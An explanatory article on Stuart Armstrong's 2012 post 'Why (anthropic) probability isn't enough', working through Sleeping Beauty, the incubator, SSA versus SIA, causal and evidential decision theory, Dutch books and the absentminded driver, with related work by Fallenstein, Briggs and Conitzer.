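# "Why (anthropic) probability isn't enough": Stuart Armstrong's argument and Benja Fallenstein's related work

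## What does the post claim, and who wrote it?

"Why (anthropic) probability isn't enough" is a short 2012 post on LessWrong, a community forum about reasoning and decisions. In it, Stuart Armstrong argues that a person who may be one of several identical copies cannot work out what to do from probabilities alone. Her decision also depends on her decision theory (the rule she uses to rank her options) and on how much she cares about her copies.

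In the puzzles he has in mind, the number of people who exist, or the number of times one person wakes up, depends on the event those people are trying to guess. An anthropic probability is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis after taking into account that she exists, or that she may be any of several copies. The word "anthropic" goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter. The mathematician Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, calls it a flawed term, since the observers need not be human. Barlow also describes a version of the problem from cosmology. It may be that only a small share of the possible values of the physical constants allows complex chemistry, and that observers need complex chemistry. If so, any observer who measures the constants will find values that permit her existence, and people dispute whether she learns anything by doing so.

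### Authorship and dates

Armstrong published the post on LessWrong on 13 December 2012 to present a technical report he had written at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. The institute's own list, *Archived Papers*, includes the report as number 2012-2, with Armstrong as sole author. A library record for the report, *Anthropics*, gives the year as 2016, but it must have appeared earlier, because readers were already discussing it in the comments under the 2012 post and Armstrong cites it as a 2012 work in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). 2016 is probably the year someone added the report to a catalogue.

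In the abstract, Armstrong complains that writers on these puzzles put too much weight on anthropic probabilities and neglect other factors, such as whether the copies think of their actions as linked. He told a reader in the comments that the report made simplifying assumptions to illustrate a point, and that the real results were in a longer paper on what he calls anthropic decision theory. That paper was then in draft, and the 2017 text is a later version.

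Benja Fallenstein wrote two related posts, but neither "Why (anthropic) probability isn't enough" nor the report. *SUDT* presents a small formal theory for solving anthropic problems, and a companion post describes what goes wrong when people update on their own existence while their choices affect whether they exist. Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) with Nate Soares.

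### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The best-known anthropic puzzle is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, experimenters explain the procedure to Beauty, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her only on Monday if the coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. In the tails case, they give her a drug after the Monday awakening that erases her memory of it. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. The puzzle is what probability she should then give to heads.

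The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which nobody exists before the coin toss. A machine, the incubator, tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person, in Room 1. If it lands tails, it creates two identical people, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. The rooms look the same from inside. Each person knows the set-up but can't see her room number.

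Barlow notes a dispute over whether the two puzzles must have the same answer. The incubator suits Armstrong's purposes better because Beauty's concern for her other awakening is an assumption that is easy to overlook. Most people care about their own Tuesday, even one on which they will have forgotten Monday. The two people whom the incubator creates after tails have no shared past and may feel no loyalty to each other. The puzzle's description leaves open whether one of them would give up a chocolate so that the other could have three.

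### Two rules for the probability

Most of the literature relies on one of two rules. One is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in your reference class within the actual world. Here the reference class can be everyone the incubator creates. You give the heads world and the tails world their ordinary probabilities of 1/2 each, then divide each world's probability equally among the people in it. The one person in the heads world gets 1/2 and the two people in the tails world get 1/4 each, so the probability of tails is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

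Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you. The heads world has weight 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and the tails world has weight 1/2 × 2 = 1. The weights add up to 3/2, so the probability of tails is 1 ÷ 3/2 = 2/3. Armstrong puts the same rule another way: reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers you might possibly be. There are three of these, each in a world with the same prior probability, so each gets 1/3. (Bostrom used the name SIA for a narrower principle, which gives this result only in combination with SSA. Armstrong's usage is now the common one.)

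| Where you might be | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Room 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Room 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Room 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Probability of tails** | **1/2** | **2/3** |

The rules also give different probabilities once a person learns her room number. If a sign lights up and she reads "Room 1", the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3 under SSA, and from 1/3 to 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2 under SIA.

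That SSA result depends on the reference class. In "Observation Selection Theory", a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom considers an incubator whose occupants spend an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when they can see the colour of their beards. Seeing a black beard is equivalent to seeing the Room 1 sign, because a black-bearded person exists however the coin lands. If every hour of every person's life belongs to one reference class, a person who sees a black beard should give 2/3 to the outcome in which he is alone. Bostrom then puts the person who has seen his beard in a separate reference class, which returns the probability to 1/2. He justifies this by arguing that the person's information is importantly different from that of the people still in the dark. The change removes the unwelcome shift, but it also means that SSA gives no probability until someone has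 chosen the reference class.

### Halfers and thirders

In Sleeping Beauty, halfers give heads a probability of 1/2, which is the answer SSA leads to, and thirders give it 1/3, which is the answer SIA leads to. Versions of the puzzle had circulated earlier, but the published dispute began when the philosopher Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in 2000 and David Lewis replied in defence of 1/2.

Elga's argument, as Barlow sets it out, needs only two premises. If Beauty learns that the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, since she cannot tell them apart. If she learns that it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the experimenters wake her on Monday in any case and could put off the toss until that afternoon, and an untossed fair coin has an even chance of heads. The first premise implies that "tails and Monday" is as likely as "tails and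 Tuesday", and the second that "heads and Monday" is as likely as "tails and Monday". These three cases are the only possibilities, so each has probability 1/3. Heads occurs in only one of them, so its probability is 1/3.

Lewis held that Beauty gets no new evidence about the coin when she wakes, because she already knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once. Barlow connects the halfer answer to Lewis's Principal Principle, which says roughly that one should keep to the objective chance unless one has further evidence. The drawback is the shift described above, in which a halfer of this kind who learns that it is Monday must give 2/3 to heads, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Double halfers avoid this by staying at 1/2 on Monday too, but they have to change the standard definition of conditional probability.

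Thirders' reasoning leads to problems when it is applied to larger worlds. Bostrom imagined a philosopher faced with two theories that physics leaves equally likely, one with a trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion trillion. Under SIA, the philosopher favors the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and keeps betting on it despite strong experimental evidence against it. Barlow cites a review in which Peter Winkler suggests that most philosophers are thirders, and that published papers don't reflect this because people who think a question is settled seldom write about it.

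By 2017 Armstrong saw the dispute as a clash of three intuitions: that heads has probability 1/2 when Beauty wakes, that it has probability 1/2 once she knows it is Monday, and that she should update on "it is Monday" by the ordinary rule. The third makes the first two incompatible, so each camp drops one of the three. Armstrong concluded that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. This goes further than the 2012 title, which is compatible with probability being necessary but not sufficient.

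### Causal and evidential decision theory

After tails, the people in Room 1 and Room 2 are identical and have the same evidence, so they will reason and choose alike, though neither can affect the other. When the person in Room 1 weighs her options, may she take into account what her choice shows about the choice in Room 2?

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) answers no, because she chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, and nothing she does in Room 1 affects Room 2. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) answers yes, because she chooses the act with the highest expected value given that she performs it, taking into account what her act shows about her copies' acts. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split to a small technical choice. Both theories have agents maximise expected utility over possible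 states of the world that must be independent of the agent's act, but CDT requires causal independence, while EDT requires that the act carry no information about the state.

The disagreement is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The CDT agent reasons that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does, so she defects, and so does her twin. The EDT agent reasons that her twin will do as she does, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

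CDT and EDT agree in most everyday decisions, because other people's choices do not mirror one's own so exactly. The incubator set-up includes this exact mirroring, so it is hard to avoid choosing between the two theories.

### Why the probability of heads does not settle a bet

Armstrong argues that repeating the experiment many times doesn't settle the probability, because the results can be counted in two ways. Over 1,000 tosses, about 500 land heads and produce 500 people, while about 500 land tails and produce 1,000 people. If everyone guesses tails, the guess is right in half of the experiments, but two thirds of the people are right. Counting experiments favours halfers, counting people favours thirders, and the idea of long-run frequency doesn't determine which count to use. Armstrong finds the same problem in the Bayesian account, where a probability is a degree of belief. A well-calibrated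 person who gives something a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but that could mean half of her guesses or half of the experiments.

The missing details matter more once money is at stake. Suppose the experimenters ask each person to name a side of the coin, and a correct "heads" earns £3 while a correct "tails" earns £2. A halfer gives each side a probability of 1/2. Suppose also that all winnings go to a charity, the only thing she cares about. Naming heads is worth 1/2 × £3 = £1.50. The value of naming tails depends on how often the experimenters pay. If they pay once per experiment, however many people answer, naming tails is worth 1/2 × £2 = £1, so she should name heads.

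If they pay for every correct answer, the charity receives £4 after tails, because both people name the same side. An EDT agent counts the full £4, so tails is worth 1/2 × £4 = £2 to her, and she names tails. A CDT agent with the same probabilities and the same charity counts only the £2 that her own answer brings in, so tails is still worth £1 to her, and she names heads.

Now suppose the winners keep their own prizes and the halfer follows EDT. If she wants to maximise the total gain of everyone in the experiment, tails is worth £2 to her and she names it. If she cares about the average gain per person, the two £2 prizes average £2, so tails is worth £1 to her and she names heads. She also names heads if she cares only about her own prize, although "selfish" is hard to define when copies are involved. She gives tails a probability of 1/2 in all of these cases.

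Some philosophers, including Rachael Briggs and Christopher Hitchcock, have tried to work backwards from bets to the probability. They use Dutch book arguments, which show that a person with the wrong probabilities would accept a set of bets that loses her money however the coin lands, to support the thirder answer. Armstrong replies that the argument contains a hidden assumption about how much each copy values the others. A sure loss for "Beauty" is spread over several awakenings or several people, and someone has to decide whether to add those losses together.

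## Why do agents with different probabilities place the same bet?

Whether to add several copies' losses together depends on how much the copies care about each other and how much of a joint result each copy attributes to her own choice. Armstrong argues that a difference in attribution can exactly offset a difference in probability, so that a halfer and a thirder always make the same decisions.

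### Linked decisions

Suppose the coin lands tails and the experimenters make the same offer to the people in Room 1 and Room 2. Each person can accept or refuse, which gives four combinations, but the two in which they decide differently can't happen because the copies reason identically. Their decisions are therefore linked. Armstrong defines a linking more generally as any restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. He notes that identical people could choose to accept with a certain probability, but they would both choose the same probability.

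### Total and divided responsibility

A copy who takes total responsibility counts the whole effect of the linked decision as the effect of her own choice, while one who takes divided responsibility divides that effect by the number of linked agents and counts only her share.

Armstrong explained the difference to a reader with the example of a vote. A policy that would benefit ten people passes only if all ten vote for it. Each voter could think that her vote made the whole difference between having the policy and not having it, or only a tenth of that difference. Armstrong finds the second view more intuitive in many ways. Suppose the rule changed so that each "yes" brought about one tenth of the policy. If all ten vote identically, the result is the same under both rules, and it is hard to see why a voter should value her vote differently.

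When the number of voters is fixed, both views of responsibility lead to the same vote. If the policy brings the group £100 and costs it £60, a voter with total responsibility compares £100 with £60, and one with divided responsibility compares £10 with £6, so both vote yes. The choice of view matters only when people don't know how many of them there are, as in anthropic puzzles, because dividing by the number of copies then reduces the stakes more in some possible worlds than in others.

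### A coupon that pays on tails

Armstrong turns Sleeping Beauty into a decision problem by offering her a coupon every time she wakes. The coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she has to decide how much she would pay for it. In the incubator, every person gets the same offer. Armstrong assumes each extra pound is worth as much as the last. The seller is a machine without feelings, since a thorough altruist would otherwise have to consider the seller's profits.

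Suppose the coupon costs x pounds and each copy values the others' gains as much as her own. If they buy after heads, one person loses x. If they buy after tails, two people gain 1 − x each, or 2(1 − x) in total. A copy with divided responsibility counts half of that total, which is 1 − x.

| Probability rule | Responsibility | Expected value of buying | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Divided | (1/3)(−x) + (2/3)(1 − x) = 2/3 − x | £2/3 |
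| SSA | Total | (1/2)(−x) + (1/2) · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| SSA | Divided | (1/2)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| SIA | Total | (1/3)(−x) + (2/3) · 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3 | £4/5 |

The thirder with divided responsibility and the halfer with total responsibility both stop buying when the price reaches two thirds of a pound, although they value the purchase differently. At 60p, the thirder expects to gain about 7p and the halfer 10p. At 70p, they expect to lose about 3p and 5p respectively. They place the same bet because, at every price, they agree on whether buying is better than refusing.

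The other two pairings differ in how often they count the extra person in the tails world. A halfer with divided responsibility never counts the extra person, and pays at most 50p. A thirder with total responsibility counts the extra person twice, first by raising the probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and then by doubling the gain. This thirder pays up to 80p, as though the probability of heads were only 1/5.

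Critics call this double-counting, and it can occur without amnesia or incubators. Anthony DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, quotes an example from the researcher Paul Christiano. You give a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true and check it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random. The calculator shows "true". Christiano thinks you should clearly bet as if the probability were 99%. Now suppose you have a great many copies, each with her own calculator. About 99% of them see "true" if the statement is true, and about 1% if it is false, so seeing "true" gives you odds of 99 to 1. If you also count the winnings of every copy who sees what you see, you multiply by 99 again and bet at odds of 9,801 to 1, a probability of about 99.99%.

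### Why the agreement is general

The agents who agree at £2/3 would also agree with each other if the coin were biased or the number of copies were different. For each world w in any set of possible worlds, let P(w) be its prior probability, N(w) the number of linked copies in it, and U(w) the total effect of a given option if all those copies choose it. Assume that every world contains at least one copy and that SSA's reference class is exactly the set of linked copies.

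Under SIA, the probability of w is P(w)N(w)/K. Here K is the sum of P(w)N(w) over all the worlds, which is the expected number of copies. With divided responsibility, a copy counts the effect in w as U(w)/N(w). When she multiplies the two, N(w) cancels:

[P(w)N(w)/K] × [U(w)/N(w)] = P(w)U(w)/K

Under SSA, the probability of w is just P(w), and with total responsibility a copy counts the whole of U(w). The product is P(w)U(w).

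Each agent then adds up her products over all the worlds. The thirder's total is the halfer's divided by K. Since K is positive and the same for every option, dividing by it doesn't change which option has the highest total. In the incubator, K is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2, so the halfer expected 10p from the coupon and the thirder expected about 7p.

The two agents can disagree greatly about the probability and still place the same bet. If tails created 1,000 people, the thirder would give tails a probability of 1000/1001, while the halfer would stay at 1/2. A thirder with divided responsibility and a halfer with total responsibility would both pay up to about 99.9p for the coupon.

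The proof also works when the stakes don't grow with the number of people. The halfer who counted the whole payment in the earlier guessing game with the charity guessed heads if the experimenters paid once per experiment, and tails if they paid for every correct answer. The thirder with divided responsibility makes the same choices. Guessing heads is worth £1 to her in both cases, while guessing tails is worth about 67p in the first and £1.33 in the second.

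### From responsibility to decision theories

The proof is short, and one of Armstrong's readers thought it was trivial, because your probabilities can't fix your decisions if you may divide the value of each world by any number you like. The reader also doubted that responsibility belongs in a decision theory, whose purpose is to achieve your goals, not to avoid blame. Armstrong accepted the reader's description of the mathematics but said that divided responsibility was an idea others had already proposed, not "just a hack" of his own.

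A better reply for separate bets such as the coupons is that an altruistic CDT agent divides the effect by two without thinking about responsibility. In the tails world, she may be sure that the other copy will buy a coupon, but she treats that purchase as outside her control. Its result is the same whether she buys or refuses, so it drops out of the comparison. She counts only the 1 − x that her own coupon adds, which is exactly half of the joint gain.

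An altruistic EDT agent compares a world in which both copies buy with one in which both refuse. The difference is the whole joint gain, 2(1 − x). For these bets, CDT therefore has the same effect as divided responsibility, and EDT has the same effect as total responsibility. A CDT agent who uses SIA and an EDT agent who uses SSA both buy at prices below £2/3. Armstrong says that such agents "generally" reach the same decisions, but he told a reader that this equivalence was somewhat more debatable than the one about responsibility. His caution seems right, because when one payment depends on everyone's answer, as in the unanimous vote, a CDT agent's share depends on what she expects the others to do and may not equal the total divided by the number of voters.

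The agents' values can also compensate for the difference between CDT and EDT. An EDT agent who is selfish, in the sense that she cares only about her own coupon, knows that if she buys, the other copy buys too, but she places no value on the other copy's pound. After tails she therefore counts 1 − x. The altruistic CDT agent also counts 1 − x, because her decision doesn't cause the other copy to buy. Both will pay up to £2/3 if they use SIA, and up to £1/2 if they use SSA.

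### What an observer can learn from the bets

Suppose an observer sees someone in the incubator buy the coupon at 60p and refuse it at 70p. The buyer may be a thirder who follows CDT, a selfish thirder who follows EDT, or an altruistic halfer who follows EDT. The observer can't tell from the bets whether she gives tails a probability of 2/3 or 1/2. Armstrong adds that the observer can't infer her decision theory either, since a different probability could make up for a different theory.

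Readers had challenged Armstrong on this a year before the 2012 post, in the comments on his *Anthropic decision theory I* (2011). One argued that you can calculate a rational person's probability if you know how much she values a bet and each outcome. Armstrong replied that you also need to know what impact she thinks her decision has, and in particular whether she counts her copies' acts as following from her own. He agreed that anyone who knew all of this could recover the probability. But the decision depends on her values, her probabilities and the impact she thinks it has, so someone who observes only the decision can't isolate any of the three.

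The reader's next objection was that ordinary choices have the same problem. A woman who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or she may just hate getting wet. Her choice doesn't show which, so the reader thought anthropic cases weren't different in kind. Armstrong thought that with some assumptions and a lot of observation you can work out a person's values, but that in anthropic situations you generally can't separate their probabilities from the impact they assign to their decision. His reason was that SIA with individual impact gives the same behaviour as SSA with total impact.

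I think Armstrong has the better of this exchange, and the usual method for measuring probabilities helps to show why.

We can find out how likely the woman thinks rain is by offering her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if someone draws a red ball from an urn, then varying the share of red balls until she has no preference. The share at that point equals her probability of rain, because the prize is the same in both bets and its value to her cancels out.

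In the incubator, this method wrongly gives 2/3 as the probability of tails for an altruistic halfer who follows EDT, although she believes it is 1/2. Every copy is offered a choice between £10 if the coin landed tails and £10 if a ball drawn from an urn, once for the whole experiment, is red. The halfer values the bet on tails at 1/2 × £20 = £10, because two people collect after tails. A red ball pays one person after heads and two after tails, an average of £15, so she values the bet on the urn at £15 times the share of red balls. She is therefore indifferent when that share is 2/3. An altruistic thirder who follows CDT is also indifferent at 2/3, because she compares 2/3 × £10 with £10 times the share.

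An observer could look for evidence of the buyer's decision theory elsewhere, for example in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, where everyone knows how many people there are. This would reveal the decision theory of selfish people, who cooperate under EDT and defect under CDT, but not of altruists, who cooperate under both because cooperating costs them $1,000 and gives the twin $1,000,000. Some other test might succeed, but the observer would still have to assume that the buyer uses the same decision theory in the incubator.

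### Sure losses

Armstrong regards the fact that Dutch books can't settle the choice between SSA and SIA as one of the strongest arguments for his view that probability is the wrong tool here. We can test all four pairings with a Dutch book from Briggs, which DiGiovanni restates. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening, she can take another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. The bookmaker improves every bet slightly, so she accepts any bet she would otherwise be indifferent to.

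A thirder with total responsibility values the second bet at (1/3)(−$20) + (2/3)($10) = 0, so the tiny improvement is enough for her to accept it. If the coin lands heads, she wins $15 and loses $20, and if it lands tails, she loses $15 and wins $5 twice, so she loses about $5 either way. The thirder with divided responsibility values the second bet at about −$3.33 and the halfer with total responsibility values it at about −$5, so both refuse it.

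The halfer with divided responsibility refuses it as well, but a different pair of bets guarantees her a loss. The Sunday bet loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the bet at each awakening wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She values the awakening bet at zero before the improvement, so she accepts the improved bet, and she too ends up about $5 worse off however the coin lands. The two agents who agreed on the coupon also refuse this awakening bet. The threat of a sure loss therefore counts against two combinations of probability and responsibility, one with SIA and one with SSA.

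DiGiovanni doesn't think the loss refutes even the thirder who follows EDT. The objection assumes that she is altruistic towards her other awakenings. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, because she has nothing to update on yet and can see that the two bets together lose money. If she couldn't commit, he argues, the combined loss doesn't show that she was wrong to accept the second bet, given what she believed when she woke.

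## When does the equivalence fail, and do the probabilities still matter?

The proof that a halfer with total responsibility always agrees with a thirder with divided responsibility assumed that SSA's reference class contains only the linked copies. When a commenter on Armstrong's post asked whether the result depends on this, Armstrong agreed that it only holds for a suitable reference class and added that selfish agents would also need precommitments. His report had left out these conditions for simplicity.

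### Adding a bystander

Suppose the incubator also creates one bystander, whichever way the coin lands. He knows who he is and nobody offers him a coupon, but the halfer includes him in her reference class. The class consists of the bystander and one copy after heads, or the bystander and two copies after tails. Finding that she is a copy is therefore evidence for tails. The probability of heads and being a copy is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the probability of tails and being a copy is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so she gives tails a probability of 1/3 ÷ 7/12 = 4/7.

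With total responsibility, the halfer values a coupon that costs x pounds at (3/7)(−x) + (4/7) · 2(1 − x) = 8/7 − 11x/7, so she buys at prices below £8/11, or about 73p. The thirder knows she isn't the bystander, so she leaves him out and still buys only below £2/3, or about 67p. At 70p, the halfer would therefore buy a coupon that the thirder would refuse.

If R(w) is the size of the reference class in world w, the halfer's probability for w is proportional to P(w)N(w)/R(w). Multiplying by the whole effect U(w) gives P(w)U(w) × N(w)/R(w). The factor N(w)/R(w) drops out only if the copies make up the same share of the class in every world. With one bystander after heads and two after tails, the share is 1/2 in both worlds, and the two agents agree again. A comment on *In SIA, reference classes (almost) don’t matter* gives the same formula for SSA, along with the consequence that doubling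 the class in only one world makes that world less likely. For example, if the incubator added two bystanders after tails and none after heads, the halfer would give tails a probability of only 1/3 and pay at most 50p.

A hundred bystanders in both worlds would raise the halfer's probability of tails to about 66% and the most she would pay to nearly 80p. That is almost what the thirder with total responsibility would pay, and critics accuse that thirder of double-counting. So the halfer avoids double-counting only if her reference class is narrow. In the narrowest version, SSA with a minimal reference class, the class includes only observers with exactly her evidence.

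The reader who had called Armstrong's proof trivial offered a case where it is unclear what the class should be. Experimenters toss two fair coins. If both land heads, they create a copy in each of three rooms. Otherwise they create one copy, in a room that depends on the result. A sign in each room truthfully rules out one of the other two rooms, chosen at random. Each copy picks coupon A, which gives a charity $12 after two heads and nothing otherwise, or coupon B, which gives $6 after two heads and $2.40 otherwise. The charity gets the money only if all the copies pick the same coupon.

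The thirder gives two heads a probability of 1/2. She divides the three-person payments by three, so she values A at $2 and B at $2.20. The reader calculated that a halfer with total responsibility gives two heads a probability of 1/3, values A at $4 and B at $3.60, and picks A. Armstrong replied that the halfer's probability of two heads should be 1/4, which makes A worth $3 and B worth $3.30, so she picks B.

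Armstrong and the reader had used different reference classes. Armstrong started with everyone the experimenters create and then removed the people whom the sign rules out, while the reader excluded those people from the start. Armstrong conceded that SSA allows both. He called this the old reference class problem and said it was why he had favoured SIA when he still thought anthropic probabilities were meaningful.

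### Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem

The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh devised a problem in which the same difficulty arises without copying or amnesia. Ten people sit in separate rooms, and all ten exist however a fair coin lands. If it lands heads, the experimenters tell one person, chosen at random, that she is a decider, and if it lands tails, they tell nine. Each decider says "yea" or "nay". If the deciders say "yea", a charity gets $100 after heads and $1,000 after tails. If they say "nay", it gets $700 either way. The deciders can't talk to each other, but they face the same problem, so we can assume they all give the same answer.

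Someone who learns that she is a decider has ordinary evidence for tails. She had a 1/10 chance of being chosen after heads and a 9/10 chance after tails, so she now gives tails 9/10. "Yea" seems to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, which beats $700. But before anyone learned their role, "yea" was worth 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $1,000 = $550, and all ten people would have agreed to say "nay". If the deciders follow their updated probabilities, the charity gets $150 less on average than if they had said "nay".

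Under divided responsibility, a decider counts only her share of the payoff, which makes "nay" the better choice again. She values "yea" at 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110, and "nay" at 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9 = $140. These are the ex ante figures divided by five, the expected number of deciders.

A commenter discussing a similar puzzle with coloured marbles suggested another way to see the division. Suppose the experimenters pick one decider at random and act on her answer. A decider's answer can matter only if she is picked, which is certain after heads and has a probability of 1/9 after tails. Given that her answer matters, the odds of tails to heads are (9/10 × 1/9) to (1/10 × 1), or even, so she says "nay". The 1/9 here is an ordinary probability, so justifying it doesn't require a theory of responsibility.

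The reader with the two coins raised Psy-Kosh's problem as an objection to SSA with total responsibility. If the reference class is all ten people, SSA gives tails a probability of 9/10, as SIA does. A halfer who takes total responsibility then says "yea", while a thirder who divides it says "nay". The deciders make up a tenth of the class after heads and nine tenths after tails, so the condition for agreement fails.

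The halfer could restore the agreement by counting only deciders in her reference class, which would return her to 1/2 and to "nay". But she would then have to give up 9/10, which is a sound probability. She existed before the toss and knew her chances of being chosen, so 9/10 follows from an ordinary calculation that halfers and thirders have no reason to dispute.

Armstrong replied that the people who share your evidence can be a different group from the people whose decisions are linked to yours, and that anthropic probabilities can't deal with the second group. He didn't defend the pairing, and he gave these points as his reason for preferring anthropic decision theory. In his paper on that theory, Armstrong also says that his treatment of identical agents fails for agents who aren't identical, and he offers the new theory as a minimal extension.

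### Which probability suits which decision theory?

In 2010 Rachael Briggs proved a version of the equivalence that uses CDT and EDT in place of responsibility. The totals again differ only by a constant factor, so a thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT accept the same bets. Briggs also showed that neither is vulnerable to a Dutch book. The proof requires that the copies all bet the same way, that accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin, and that accepting has no effects beyond the stated payoff.

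Briggs concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Armstrong used much the same algebra to argue that bets can't settle which probability is right. The two conclusions are compatible, since Briggs's recommendations apply only to someone who has already chosen a decision theory.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), by Vincent Conitzer, has a simple example of a mismatched pair. At each awakening Beauty chooses Left, which pays 5 after heads, or Right, which pays 2 after tails. Ex ante, Left is worth 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 and Right is worth 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2. A thirder who follows EDT double-counts the second awakening. She values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she picks Right.

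Even the halfer who follows EDT can go wrong if her copies have slightly different evidence. In Michael Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty, a friend rolls a die and leaves a piece of coloured paper by Beauty's bed. If the roll is odd, the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday. If it is even, the colours are swapped. When Beauty wakes and sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll, because in that case she would wake only on Monday and see blue. The other three combinations of coin and roll had equal prior probabilities, so a halfer who uses the minimal reference class must now give heads 1/3.

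The colour should make no difference to her bets, so she may well expect to make the same decision when she sees blue. If she counts the winnings from both awakenings, she will pay up to 80p for the coupon. She will also accept the pair of bets in Briggs's Dutch book against the thirder who takes total responsibility, and lose about $5 however the coin lands.

Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) constructs a Dutch book for another variant of the problem and argues that it works against EDT agents whether they are halfers or thirders. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* uses this result to question the special status of EDT with the minimal class. As he understands it, the proof that this pairing is best ex ante requires that the agents who act as you do are exactly those with your evidence, and that you care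 about their payoffs as much as your own. The first condition fails in Conitzer's case, and the second fails for agents who are selfish in the ordinary sense.

A more recent proposal, *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), changes what Beauty maximises by having her follow the Kelly criterion, which means staking the share of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Her plan on Sunday then matches the bets she wants to make when she wakes, and she can't be Dutch-booked. If a coupon costs 50p and she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time she wakes, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − f and tails by (1 + f)². On Sunday she maximises the expected logarithm, (1/2)ln(1 − f) + ln(1 + f), which is highest when f is 1/3. On waking as a thirder, she maximises (1/3)ln(1 − f) + (2/3)ln(1 + f) for the bet in front of her. This is two thirds of the Sunday expression, so she again stakes a third of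 her wealth.

### The absentminded driver

Briggs's proof covers bets that pay separately at each awakening. In the absentminded driver, a standard problem, one payoff depends on several decisions instead. The driver's route has two exits that look the same, and at the second she can't remember whether she has already passed the first. In a version by the researcher Wei Dai, leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2, so she should keep driving.

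Suppose, though, that she follows CDT with SIA and that her policy is always to exit. She is then certain that she is at the first exit, because she never reaches the second. If she drove on just this once, she would still leave at the second exit and get 0. Exiting now gives her 1, so she sees no reason to change. An EDT driver reasons that if she drives on at this exit, she will drive on at the other too and get 2.

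*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that the CDT driver's calculation is odd because she considers acting differently at two places she can't tell apart, a policy she could not have chosen at the start.

If the driver continues at each exit with probability p, the ex ante value of her policy is (1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p². This equals 1 at p = 0, where a small increase in p lowers it, and 2 at p = 1. The value is lowest at p = 1/4, where it equals 0.875. The CDT driver has no reason to change that policy either, because driving on and exiting are worth the same to her. She gives the first exit a probability of 4/5 and the second 1/5, so driving on is worth 4/5 × 0.5 + 1/5 × 2 = 0.8 and exiting is worth 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0 = 0.8.

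*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives a general theorem for this. The policies that a CDT agent with thirder probabilities would keep are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the ex ante problem, which are the policies that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum. Some of them are only local maxima, or even minima. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes this class of problems as maximising a polynomial, of which 1 − p + 2p² is a small example.

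Jessica Taylor had reached a related result for what she calls memoryless Cartesian environments, where an agent acts only on its current observation. Every policy that is best ex ante satisfies CDT with SIA, but so do some policies that aren't. Caspar Oesterheld found a similar result for EDT with the minimal version of SSA. *CDT=EDT=UDT* at first summarized these findings by equating both pairings with updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that is best ex ante. Wei Dai objected that the three differ in how well they coordinate agents. CDT with SIA can't coordinate even agents who see the same thing. EDT with SSA can do that but can't coordinate agents who see different things, and updateless decision theory can do at least some of both. The post's author accepted the correction and no longer endorses the research direction the post proposed.

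### Information and prediction

The driver's probability of being at the second exit depends on her policy. It is 0 if she always exits and 1/2 if she never does. The reader who attacked total responsibility thought this dependence was the strongest argument against using anthropic probabilities in decisions. Another commenter, Manfred, replied that the driver's probabilities are still accurate. They match how often she would find herself at each exit, even though she can no longer use them in the usual way to choose.

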